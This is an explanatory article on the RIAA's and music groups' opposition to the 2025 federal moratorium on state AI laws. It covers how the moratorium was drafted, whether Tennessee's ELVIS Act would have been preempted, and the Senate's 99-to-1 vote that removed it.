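# The RIAA's opposition to the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

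## The moratorium, the ELVIS Act and the RIAA

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing their laws on artificial intelligence (AI) for ten years. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the trade body for US record companies, and other music groups opposed the provision because it threatened state laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers against unauthorized imitation of their voices. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, and the bill became law without it three days later.

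### Preemption by way of the budget

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can, within its powers, override state law. This is called preemption, and Congress often does it by replacing state rules with a national one. The 2025 provision, generally known as the moratorium, would have made states stop enforcing their AI laws without putting anything in their place. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a white paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, conceded that a single set of rules would spare small companies the expense of following many, but objected that this particular text would leave a "regulatory vacuum".

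The moratorium's supporters put it in a reconciliation bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which contained much of President Donald Trump's tax and spending program. A reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, rather than the 60 votes most legislation needs to get past a filibuster. Republicans held a majority, so the moratorium could have passed without Democratic votes.

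A reconciliation bill may contain only budgetary provisions. The Center for American Progress explains in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025) that the Senate's Byrd rule excludes any provision that leaves the budget unchanged or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who advises on procedure, reviews the text for such provisions. A ban on enforcing state laws costs the Treasury nothing in itself, so its supporters had to give it a budgetary purpose to include it in the bill. The drafters in both chambers paired it with $500 million of new spending, though on different things.

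### The House version

In the House bill, the moratorium was subsection (c) of section 43201. The rest of the section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to replace old computer systems with commercial AI and improve its cybersecurity. AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, gives the text. For ten years from enactment, no state or political subdivision, such as a county or city, could enforce any law or regulation of its own "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". Trump signed the bill on 4 July 2025, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, so the ban would have lasted until July 2035 had it stayed in the bill.

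Because the clause used the verb "enforce", legislatures could still have passed AI laws, and existing ones would have stayed on the books, but for a decade states could not have enforced them against the technology they covered. The clause's definitions also gave it a wide reach. An "automated decision system" was any computational process, including one derived from ordinary statistical modeling or data analytics, that produced a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision. Haykel thought this broad enough to cover social media algorithms and some data privacy laws.

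An earlier draft of the moratorium, in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025), covered any law "regulating" AI and had no reference to interstate commerce. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reported that the House added the longer list of verbs and the commerce phrase before passing the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. The House also added an exemption for state laws with criminal penalties, alongside the existing exceptions for laws that ease the adoption of AI and for generally applicable laws.

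### The Senate version and the broadband money

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, released a different version of the moratorium on 5 June. It was placed in the 2021 statute that created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund to bring high-speed internet to areas that lack it. The full text, which TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reprints, added $500 million to the program and allowed spending on AI infrastructure as well as broadband. A new subsection (p) barred the government from committing program money to a state that did not comply with the moratorium in subsection (q). Another amendment let the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, take back grants from such a state.

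Subsection (q) forbade every "eligible entity", in practice every state, to enforce its AI laws for ten years, whether or not it accepted the funding. Republican materials nonetheless described the moratorium as a condition on funding, which implies that a state could keep its AI laws by declining the money. The Center for American Progress read the subsection as an outright federal ban with an added funding penalty. On that reading, it was also likely to fail the Byrd rule, for the same reason as the House version.

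The committee rewrote the moratorium as a "temporary pause", and the parliamentarian had approved the new text by 23 June, when Axios (2025) saw it. The pause now applied only to states to which the government committed program money after the bill became law. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, a one-page summary for Cruz's side, states could apply for part of a new $500 million fund for deploying AI, of which NTIA would spend $25 million on negotiating bulk purchasing terms. A state that took a share had to use those terms, or find others at least as cheap, and had to pause its AI restrictions for ten years.

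The $500 million usually given as the sum at stake was the national total, and the committee's summary does not break it down by state. Without the $25 million, an even split would have given each of the fifty states $9.5 million. Many states could have turned that down without much hardship. In a letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, opponents predicted that they would, leaving the patchwork of state laws that Cruz complained of largely unchanged.

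Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that states stood to lose far more. NTIA had already "obligated", or legally committed, the original $42.45 billion to the states, but the states had not yet passed any of it on to the companies that would build the networks. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell pointed out that the new conditions covered money obligated under "this section", which was the whole BEAD statute. Every state would have to certify that it was observing the pause, even if it wanted no new money. If a state failed to do so, NTIA could cancel its grant and then offer the same money again with the pause as a condition. Cantwell gave the example of Utah, which requires businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI. Utah's BEAD allocation was $317 million, more than thirty times an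 even share of the new fund.

The Center for American Progress reached a similar view of the June text and noted a public remark by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that was hard to reconcile with Cruz's account. Lutnick had written that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI" and end "the chaos of 50 different state laws", which a program that any state could ignore was unlikely to do.

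Another rewrite followed on 27 June, after the parliamentarian advised Cruz that the approved text might break the rules. The think tank said this draft fixed nearly every problem it had found with the wider broadband money. On 30 June, when the pause was down to five years, Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that the two senators' offices still disagreed. Cruz's office maintained that a state risked its existing BEAD money only if it took some of the new money. Cantwell's office answered that a pending amendment would let Lutnick force the new money on states by refusing to approve their broadband plans unless they took it.

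What a state stood to lose depended on its choices and on whose reading of the text was right. If Cruz was right, a state that refused the offer would have given up only its share of the $500 million, probably millions of dollars. A state that accepted and then enforced its AI laws could have lost its entire broadband allocation, which neither office disputed.

### The ELVIS Act

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act was the law that mattered most to the music industry. The state legislature passed it in March 2024, and Governor Bill Lee signed it at an event on 21 March (Tennessee Governor's Office, *Gov. Lee Signs ELVIS Act Into Law*, 2024). It took effect on 1 July.

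The ELVIS Act revised an older law, under which Tennessee had since 1984 recognized a property right in a person's name, photograph and likeness, known as a right of publicity. The new Act, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 588* (2024), added the voice. It defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether the sound is the person's actual voice or a simulation, so it covers AI clones. The phrase "artificial intelligence" appears nowhere in the Act, although the governor's office presented the law as a protection against AI.

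The right belongs to everyone, famous or not. Its holder can license or sell it, and heirs keep it for ten years after the person's death, or longer if they keep using it commercially. A marked-up copy of the statute, Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), shows how much the revision expanded what counts as a violation. The old law applied to people who knowingly used someone's identity in advertising or fundraising without consent. That liability remains and now covers the voice, but it would not obviously have applied to a fake song on a streaming service, because the song does not advertise anything. The 2024 Act therefore also imposes liability on anyone who publishes, performs, distributes or transmits a person's voice or likeness, knowing that the person did not authorize the use.

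The ELVIS Act also makes those who make or distribute cloning tools liable, even if somebody else produces the fake. It applies to anyone who makes available "an algorithm, software, tool, or other technology, service, or device" whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice or likeness, knowing that the individual did not authorize it. An app built to sing like one named star fits that description well, but a general music generator that can be prompted to imitate the same singer is a harder case because the imitation is not its main function.

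Under a new subsection, if a record company has a contract for someone's "exclusive personal services as a recording artist", or an exclusive license to distribute that artist's recordings, either the company or the artist may sue. The company does not have to own the artist's right of publicity. This is valuable to labels because they can sue over a voice clone without waiting for the singer to hire a lawyer.

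A successful plaintiff can recover actual damages and the defendant's profits, and a court can order the offender to stop and have the infringing material seized or destroyed. Unauthorized use is also a Class A misdemeanor, as it was under the earlier law. The Act exempts uses such as news, commentary, scholarship, satire and parody, to the extent that the First Amendment protects them.

### The RIAA and the Human Artistry Campaign

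The RIAA lobbies for the recorded music industry in Washington and in the states, and runs the industry's litigation against piracy. The RIAA says on the page *Singer-Actor FKA twigs & Warner Music Group CEO Robert Kyncl Advocate* that it has "several hundred members", from the largest groups to artist-owned labels. The three major companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, are all members. The RIAA claims that its members create, manufacture or distribute nearly 85 percent of all legitimate recorded music in the United States, according to Music Business Worldwide.

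Mitch Glazier has been the RIAA's chief executive since 2019 and is also its chairman. Before joining the association, he was chief counsel for intellectual property to the House Judiciary Committee. The RIAA's *Board & Executives* lists the ELVIS Act among the measures that its policy team worked to shape. The association had a stake in the moratorium fight both because it had helped to bring about the Tennessee law and because that law gave its members a right to sue.

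Much of the RIAA's campaigning on AI goes through a coalition, the Human Artistry Campaign. Music Business Worldwide's *Human Artistry Campaign* page credits the RIAA and the National Music Publishers' Association with forming it. The RIAA's launch announcement, *Human Artistry Campaign Launches, Announces AI Principles* (2023), describes it only as "a broad coalition" of more than 40 groups, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and the players' unions of American football, baseball and ice hockey. The founding principles of March 2023 already contained the position the groups defended two years later. Under these principles, AI companies should use performers' voices and likenesses only with consent and payment, comply with "all relevant state and federal laws", and get no new exemptions from intellectual property law.

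By May 2025 the coalition had grown to more than 180 organizations in 34 countries. On 23 May, the day after the House vote, the Human Artistry Campaign (2025) wrote to the Senate against the moratorium, objecting that it would wipe out dozens of state laws. The American Federation of Musicians and the Future of Music Coalition went further. They, but not the RIAA, signed Demand Progress' broader letter of 25 June, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), which rejected any version of the moratorium.

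The RIAA did not object to federal law as such. In a statement on the day of the Senate vote, Glazier said that federal and state governments "both have a critical role to play" (RIAA, 2025). The industry wanted Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, which would give every person a national right over realistic computer-generated imitations of their voice or appearance, known as digital replicas.

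## The arguments for and against, and whether the ELVIS Act was at risk

Business groups wanted the moratorium because they feared having to follow different AI rules in every state. Musicians opposed it because state law gave them protections that Congress had not. Cruz said the moratorium would not affect the ELVIS Act, but Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, feared that it would. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise text that was supposed to settle the matter.

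### The case for the moratorium

On 9 June 2025 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and more than 150 other business associations, including Tennessee's state chamber, wrote to Senate leaders in support of a ten-year moratorium. State and local lawmakers had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills since January, and the associations expected a "growing patchwork" of rules. They thought small businesses would suffer most because they can't easily pay to find out what each state requires. According to a 2024 Chamber report they cited, a quarter of small-business owners were avoiding AI tools because of legal or compliance worries.

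Neither figure measures what it cost to comply with state AI laws. A bill costs businesses nothing until it becomes law, and many bills never do. Supporters sometimes overlooked the difference between bills and laws. For example, *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, referred to "over 1,000 AI-related laws". The owners' worries could have been about federal law as easily as state law.

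The associations also argued that a state could not avoid the problem by declining to regulate. A company that sells one product nationwide will design it to satisfy the strictest large state, so customers elsewhere get the restricted version too. In Consumer Choice Center's *Blackburn-Cruz 'AI Moratorium' compromise is a win for tech consumers*, Yaël Ossowski predicted that companies would "default to California rules" even in South Dakota or Kansas. Cruz's one-page summary for the Senate Commerce Committee objected to this on democratic grounds, arguing that every American deserved a voice in shaping AI and that no single state should set the rules for everyone. This was probably the supporters' best argument, and it also applies to the ELVIS Act. A company that offers a voice tool online can't easily keep it out of Tennessee, so it may well follow Tennessee's rule everywhere.

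Cruz presented the moratorium above all as a way to beat China. In his summary, he warned that the United States could lose its lead in AI unless Congress acted soon, but he did not name a state law that had slowed an American developer. A ban on cloning singers without permission seems unlikely to help China much. Laws that require audits or regular reports are a more plausible obstacle. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) gave the example of two bills then pending in New York and Illinois, which together would have required AI developers to file special reports and undergo regular outside audits.

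Frazier and Thierer also answered the complaint that Congress was removing state rules without replacing them. They argued that Congress had done the same in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which overrode state and local rules that kept companies from offering telecommunications services, and in the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped discriminatory taxes on online commerce. They added that general laws on deceptive practices, discrimination and defective products would still have applied to AI. But telephone companies already had a federal regulator in 1996, whereas a singer whose voice was cloned had no federal right of publicity.

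### The music industry's case

The Human Artistry Campaign's letter of 23 May centered on the lack of any federal replacement for the state laws. Its signatories accepted that in many areas a national standard would protect people better and make business more predictable. They objected that Congress usually sets minimum federal protections before overriding state laws, and that this bill set none. Thirty-three organizations signed, including SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and A2IM, which represents independent record labels. The RIAA is not listed among the signatories, although it had helped found the campaign.

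The signatories feared losing state laws against "invasive AI deepfakes", a category that would include voice clones, though the letter did not mention the ELVIS Act by name. They also feared losing state laws that make AI companies disclose their training data. Without such laws, they argued, creators might be unable to prove that a company had taken their work.

California had already passed a law requiring developers of generative AI to publish certain information about their training data by 1 January 2026. A songwriter who suspects that a company trained a model on her songs must prove that it copied them, but the company holds most of the evidence. She can ask a court to order the company to produce it, but normally only after she has sued, which is expensive to do on a suspicion. The published information could help her decide whether to sue, though a general description of a data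 set may not identify any particular song.

The moratorium would not have affected copyright, which is federal law, because it restrained only the states. Songwriters and record companies could still have sued AI companies for infringement. The signatories acknowledged that many forms of this copying were already illegal under federal law, but they stood to lose state laws that could help them prove it.

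Their argument here was well supported. The California law applies only to AI developers, and every version of the moratorium barred states from imposing "documentation" requirements on AI except through a more general law. Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* listed the California law first among those the moratorium would block. Cruz's assurances did not cover the California law, because they concerned laws that treat AI like any other technology.

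Songwriters of North America, a trade group, wrote to senators on 30 June, after the compromise text appeared. Its executive director, McAnally (2025), called state legislation "the only immediate and accessible avenue" many songwriters had against unauthorized use of their work and identities. McAnally opposed any moratorium, including the compromise, until Congress passed enforceable federal protections.

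This overstated what songwriters would have lost. McAnally complained that AI companies were cloning voices, mimicking songwriting styles and using copyrighted works without consent or payment. Voice laws such as the ELVIS Act cover cloning, and federal copyright law covers the use of existing songs. Neither generally protects a style, so for style imitation the moratorium would only have blocked possible future state laws.

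### What each version exempted

Cruz said in late June that the moratorium's text "does not impact in any way the Elvis Act", according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law*. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican who nearly always sided with the states, said she would probably support the moratorium if Cruz was right. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, was waiting for Cruz and Blackburn to resolve the question, which he described as one about copyright. The ELVIS Act actually creates a right of publicity, which is a matter of state law, so the moratorium could threaten it.

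The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* promised that "tech-neutral" state laws, such as those on consumer protection and intellectual property, would be unaffected. Whether the ELVIS Act qualified depended on the exceptions' wording, which kept changing.

The U.S. House version of *H.R. 1* would still have let states impose a requirement on AI through a "generally applicable law" if they imposed it "in the same manner" on other systems with comparable functions. States could also have enforced any provision "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty".

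Cruz's text of 5 June, which TCAI reprints, dropped the comparison with other systems. It exempted requirements that came from "a generally applicable law, such as a body of common law" (rules that judges develop case by case). It also dropped the exception for criminal penalties. His version therefore gave states more room to rely on general statutes but less room to rely on prosecution.

Both texts had a drafting problem because they used "and" to join the conditions for an exemption. Read literally, they exempted a law only if it existed mainly to help AI, imposed no special requirements on AI, and charged no unreasonable fees. Nobody could say the ELVIS Act existed mainly to help AI. Frazier and Thierer treated the conditions in the House text as separate exceptions. A court would have had good reason to agree with them, because otherwise the words about generally applicable laws would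 protect almost nothing, but Tennessee would still have had to persuade the court.

The compromise of 29 June, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, solved this problem by putting "or" between the first two conditions. It also shortened the pause to five years and named "rights of publicity" and the protection of a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness" as examples of generally applicable law. However, it exempted only laws that could address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", and it did not restore the exception for criminal penalties.

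Cruz's side claimed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* that the language "explicitly preserves" state authority over rights of publicity and likeness. The 29 June text at least names those rights, but the 5 June text mentions neither.

### Three uses of a singer's voice

Suppose an advertiser hires a human impersonator to sound like a Nashville star, a fan releases a song with an AI clone of her voice, and a software company sells an app built to clone it. The ELVIS Act makes all three liable if they know she has not given permission. No court ever applied the moratorium to such cases, so the outcomes below are an interpretation of the three texts. For the 29 June version, they cover the case where Tennessee had taken some of the new federal money, since the pause would not otherwise have applied to the state.

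The advertiser would very probably have been liable under every version of the moratorium. The ELVIS Act's definition of a voice covers human imitations as well as AI clones, and a suit over a human impersonator does not regulate AI. The only complication is that the moratorium barred states from enforcing "any law" that regulated AI, which taken literally might have suspended the whole ELVIS Act. But according to Cantwell's summary, states would have lost only the parts of their privacy laws that applied to AI systems. If the ELVIS Act were treated the same way, the singer could still sue the advertiser.

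The fan's case is harder, partly because the singer or her label would normally bring it, and the moratorium restrained only states and local governments. The singer could argue that it didn't cover private lawsuits at all. But the exceptions referred to "civil liability" and to common law, which are enforced mainly by private plaintiffs. There would have been little need to mention them if the moratorium never covered private suits. Cantwell also assumed in her summary that victims of sexually explicit deepfakes would lose their right to sue.

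If the moratorium did cover private suits, the singer would have needed an exception. She had a good argument for one under the House text, because the ELVIS Act treats a fake voice the same way whether the fan made it with AI or with older audio software. The Act also makes unauthorized use a crime, so Tennessee could have prosecuted the fan under the exception for criminal penalties even if a court had decided that the Act was not generally applicable. The singer might have relied on that exception for her own suit, though the phrase "to the extent" could equally have limited it to prosecutions.

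Under the 5 June text, the fan could escape both prosecution and a civil suit if the ELVIS Act was not generally applicable. The 29 June text was somewhat safer for the singer because it named voice protection, and because in this case the Act burdens a person who publishes a song and has little direct effect on any AI system.

The app seller had the best chance of escaping liability. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) wrote that the Act's provision on tools "takes direct aim at AI platforms". Under the House text, Tennessee would have argued that the provision covers any "tool, or other technology", with or without AI. The seller would have replied that no comparable product without AI was on the market, so in practice the provision applied only to AI. Frazier and Thierer, who supported the moratorium, expected litigation over the phrase "comparable functions". The criminal penalty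 would have helped Tennessee less than in the fan's case, because selling a tool is not obviously a "use" of anyone's voice.

Under the 5 June text, the app seller's case would have depended on whether a law can be generally applicable if it never mentions AI but lawmakers passed it because of AI. Bullock (2025) used the ELVIS Act to illustrate this question in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. Bullock thought four specialists might give four different answers, and had found no court decision that helped much in answering it. Under the 29 June text, the seller could have accepted that the Act was generally applicable and still argued that it placed a disproportionate burden on AI.

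Some other states' laws were more exposed to preemption than Tennessee's. A 2024 Illinois law explicitly names generative AI and gives people a right to sue over unauthorized replicas made with it. Cantwell's summary said that the Tennessee and Illinois laws could both be preempted because they "specifically call out AI", but only the Illinois law does so.

### "Undue or disproportionate burden"

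Blackburn at first welcomed the compromise. PYMNTS quoted her as saying she was pleased that Cruz had agreed to exempt laws that "protect kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals".

Within hours of the text's release, Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded in *The AI Moratorium* that it probably did not protect the ELVIS Act. The text listed several kinds of law, ending with the common law, followed by a comma and the condition about burdens. Arnold and Bullock argued that the comma suggested the condition applied to everything in the list. It would also have been strange to apply it to the common law alone, because rules that general are unlikely to weigh especially heavily on AI, while a statute on voice cloning easily could. They thought the ELVIS Act did, because it targeted AI systems and outputs "almost exclusively" and AI companies would bear nearly all of its effects.

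The privacy group EPIC (2025) agreed, arguing that laws against harm from AI burden AI disproportionately "by necessity". The AFL-CIO, the main US federation of labor unions, objected more broadly that the compromise was worse than the original, because even long-standing common law would now have to pass the burden test (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*).

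The R Street commentary rejected this reading. It argued that general laws had been exempt all along and that the compromise merely gave some examples. It said the greater danger was that states would disguise AI regulations as general laws. Reason Foundation's *Next steps after the Senate rejected an AI regulation moratorium* similarly described laws on publicity and likeness as "explicitly permitted". R Street did not analyze the grammar, but there is a reasonable argument for its view. Courts try not to read a statute in a way that makes part of it pointless, and there was little reason to name voice protection as an example if most laws protecting voices from AI would then fail the test.

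The text left open what the burden had to be disproportionate to. If a court compared the burden on AI with the burden on other technologies, as Arnold and Bullock did, the provision on cloning tools would probably fail, because most sellers of such tools are AI companies. If the court compared the burden with the law's purpose, the provision could well pass, because it leaves general-purpose AI tools alone. The end of the clause, about laws that "reasonably effectuate" their "broader underlying purposes", gives this second reading some support.

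"Almost exclusively" is also too strong for the ELVIS Act as a whole, which covers human impersonators and the misuse of real photographs and recordings. The phrase fits the tool provision better, but Skadden's *Tennessee Law Addresses Proliferation of Deepfakes* (2024) had warned that this provision might apply to any website that gave access to somebody else's tool. A company could have used that uncertainty to argue that the burden was "undue".

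Even if Tennessee had the better argument, it would probably have had to make it in court. Another commentary from the Institute for Law & AI noted that courts had read similar language in the Airline Deregulation Act as letting private companies sue to block state enforcement. An app seller could therefore have sued before Tennessee acted against it. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, Cantwell maintained that states and consumers would have to prove that their laws imposed no undue burden. The text did not specify who had to prove this, so the parties would have had to litigate that too, and a singer with a good claim could have spent much of the five years in court over whether she could bring it.

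## Senator Blackburn and the 99 to 1 vote

Marsha Blackburn opposed the moratorium in May, agreed to a shorter version on 29 June, then dropped her support a day later and helped remove the provision. The RIAA credited her and Cantwell with its removal. The ELVIS Act was one of her reasons throughout, but by the end of June she was also under pressure from many people outside the music industry.

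### Objections in May and June

On 21 May 2025, the day before the House passed its bill, Blackburn chaired a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI deepfakes. It focused on the NO FAKES Act, which she had introduced with Democrats Chris Coons and Amy Klobuchar and Republican Thom Tillis. Two witnesses, from Consumer Reports and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, also criticized the moratorium. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), Blackburn said that Tennessee needed the ELVIS Act and that Congress couldn't call for a moratorium on such laws "until we pass something that is federally preemptive". She was willing to let Congress override state law, but only after it passed its own protections.

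At the same hearing, Klobuchar argued that Congress moves faster when people want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, so suspending those rules would remove a reason to pass a federal law. Suzana Carlos, YouTube's head of music policy, had just given an example, telling senators that the NO FAKES Act, which YouTube supported, would remove the need for "a patchwork of inconsistent legal frameworks". The RIAA wanted that bill too, so it had a reason to oppose the moratorium even if the ELVIS Act was safe.

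On 18 June Blackburn held an online press conference with Cantwell and the attorneys general of their two states. She again focused on the ELVIS Act, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025). She warned that during a ten-year pause someone could build "an entire virtual you" from a performer's name, image and voice. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, thought some of his state's older laws would qualify for the moratorium's exceptions. But he expected technology companies to argue that he could not enforce any consumer protection law against a product with an AI component.

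In the Senate Commerce Committee's press release on the event, *State Attorneys General Tell Congress*, Cantwell's staff listed several kinds of law that the moratorium would block, including laws on deepfakes in political advertising. They were less certain about laws protecting musicians and other performers from digital replicas, the only kind they qualified with "possibly."

Blackburn was also negotiating in private. Axios reported on 26 June that she had sent Cruz a proposal for a two-year pause that would have exempted existing state AI laws such as the ELVIS Act, civil tort rules, and laws on children's online safety. Her spokesperson said that she did not plan to offer it as an amendment and that she "remains opposed to the provision". Her proposal would have protected the ELVIS Act more securely than any of Cruz's texts, because a court would not have had to decide whether the Act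 was generally applicable.

### The deal and its collapse

The deal of 29 June was worse for Tennessee than Blackburn's proposal. The pause would last five years instead of two, and the burden test left the ELVIS Act's protection uncertain. The deal also lacked the federal protections that she had said should come first. She had political reasons to compromise, since the Trump administration publicly backed the moratorium and she wanted the budget bill to pass quickly. Cruz said Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Associated Press).

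Opponents attacked the Blackburn-Cruz amendment the next day, and Cantwell's staff collected their statements in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. A coalition of more than 130 child safety and consumer protection organizations warned that companies could use the burden test against pending lawsuits. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, complained that the senators had drafted the text without its input. Americans for Responsible Innovation said the loophole covered "even the ELVIS Act". Republican governors and many House Republicans were also unhappy, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Senate Scraps Controversial AI Moratorium In Overnight Voting Session*.

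Blackburn withdrew that night. In a statement published in MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*, she thanked Cruz for his efforts but said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law before it blocked the states.

Earlier on 30 June, Cantwell had introduced an amendment with Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, to delete the whole moratorium, and she now introduced the same amendment with Blackburn, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, reported that Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, also sponsored the joint version.

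The Senate reached the joint amendment shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, during a "vote-a-rama", a marathon session of votes on amendments to a reconciliation bill. Blackburn told the chamber that Congress had failed to pass the NO FAKES Act or an online privacy law, and added, "But you know who has passed it? It is our states." The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1. The session had already included at least 45 votes, and no other amendment had passed.

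Music Business Worldwide's *US Senate rejects 10-year ban on state AI regulation* said Blackburn "initially supported the moratorium", but she spoke against it on 21 May, before the Senate had its own version, and again on 18 June. Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, counted her among four Republican senators who had vocally opposed it since the Senate debates began. Blackburn supported only the five-year compromise, for less than 24 hours.

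### The RIAA before and after the vote

In the RIAA's 1 July statement, Glazier applauded Blackburn and Cantwell for "persistent leadership to protect artists and rightsholders", which he said had driven the nearly unanimous result. He described the vote as a rejection of "zero-sum game thinking from some tech companies". He did not mention the ELVIS Act or the state officials and child-safety groups who had also fought the moratorium. The Human Artistry Campaign thanked the same two senators.

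The RIAA seems to have said nothing publicly about the moratorium in its own name before then. Its *Press Statements* page has no statement on the moratorium between 21 May and 1 July, although in June the association commented on a lawsuit against the AI company Midjourney and on a Supreme Court copyright case. In his written testimony for Blackburn's hearing, *Statement of Mitch Glazier*, Glazier (2025) argued only for the NO FAKES Act. He did not mention the moratorium when answering the senators' questions either.

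Lobbying disclosures do not establish whether the RIAA lobbied on the moratorium. The RIAA spent $1.9 million on federal lobbying between April and June, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025), which listed the RIAA's subjects as copyright, AI, intellectual property and trade agreements, and specifically the NO FAKES Act. For the AI company Anthropic, by contrast, it listed the AI provisions in the reconciliation bill.

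Universal Music Group did name the One Big Beautiful Bill Act in its *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the same quarter. But the bill also contained the Help Independent Tracks Succeed Act, a tax measure for music recordings. The Recording Academy celebrated both the passage of the tax measure and the end of the moratorium. Universal could have been lobbying on either or both.

The RIAA's only recorded opposition before the vote therefore came through the Human Artistry Campaign. It may have lobbied senators privately. It may also have preferred to let the coalition argue publicly, because it needed technology companies' support for the NO FAKES Act. In his testimony, Glazier praised that bill for winning over Google, OpenAI and IBM, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Cruz in May that complying with fifty sets of state rules would be hard.

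### Why the vote was so lopsided

Cruz voted to remove the moratorium, so not all 99 senators who voted that way disliked it. He had said that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. He had an interest in saying so, but one of his opponents, Common Sense Media head Jim Steyer, said that only hours before the vote "it looked like the moratorium might have survived".

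The party split in the Senate makes this plausible. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to strike the moratorium, they needed four Republicans to reach a majority. Andrews had counted four vocal Republican opponents, including Blackburn. Without her, the amendment could have failed on a 50–50 tie. This count is rough, since other Republicans may have had private doubts, but it suggests that her decision mattered a great deal.

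Once Blackburn withdrew, the moratorium's supporters had little to gain from a recorded vote. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes a story in The Hill, which reported that Cruz admitted many senators did not want to vote on the question at all. A senator who voted to keep the moratorium would probably have lost, and would also have defied Republican governors.

Keeping the moratorium would also have put the rest of the bill at risk, including Trump's tax cuts, so even senators who wanted the moratorium had good reason to drop it. The Senate passed the bill later on 1 July by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie, and one more Republican defection would have defeated it. The House then approved the Senate's text by 218 to 214, a margin that two more defections would have erased. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, was among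 the House members who had said they would not support a final bill that contained the moratorium.

Blackburn did not object to preemption if Congress passed federal protections first, so the vote did not show that 99 senators objected to preemption in general. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised after the defeat to keep working toward "state preemption in the end".

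Tillis, a lead sponsor of the NO FAKES Act, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. News reports of the vote give no reason for his choice. He had just announced that he would not seek reelection, and said this gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes as I see fit", but he was speaking generally. Two explanations are possible, though both are guesses. He may have liked the moratorium, since a senator can sponsor a federal right over digital replicas and still want fewer state AI laws. He also opposed the budget bill as a whole, so he may not have wanted to make it easier to pass by removing the moratorium.

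### How much the music industry mattered

The case for the industry's influence rests mainly on Blackburn. She represents Nashville, and she cited the ELVIS Act at the hearing in May and at the press conference in June. Her private proposal would have exempted the act. *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), which announced the amendment, put "Tennessee Creators" ahead of children in its headline. A week later, *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (Blackburn, 2025) gave the ELVIS Act as its first example of a state law worth saving. Cruz evidently thought she cared about musicians, because he agreed to name voice and likeness rights in the compromise.

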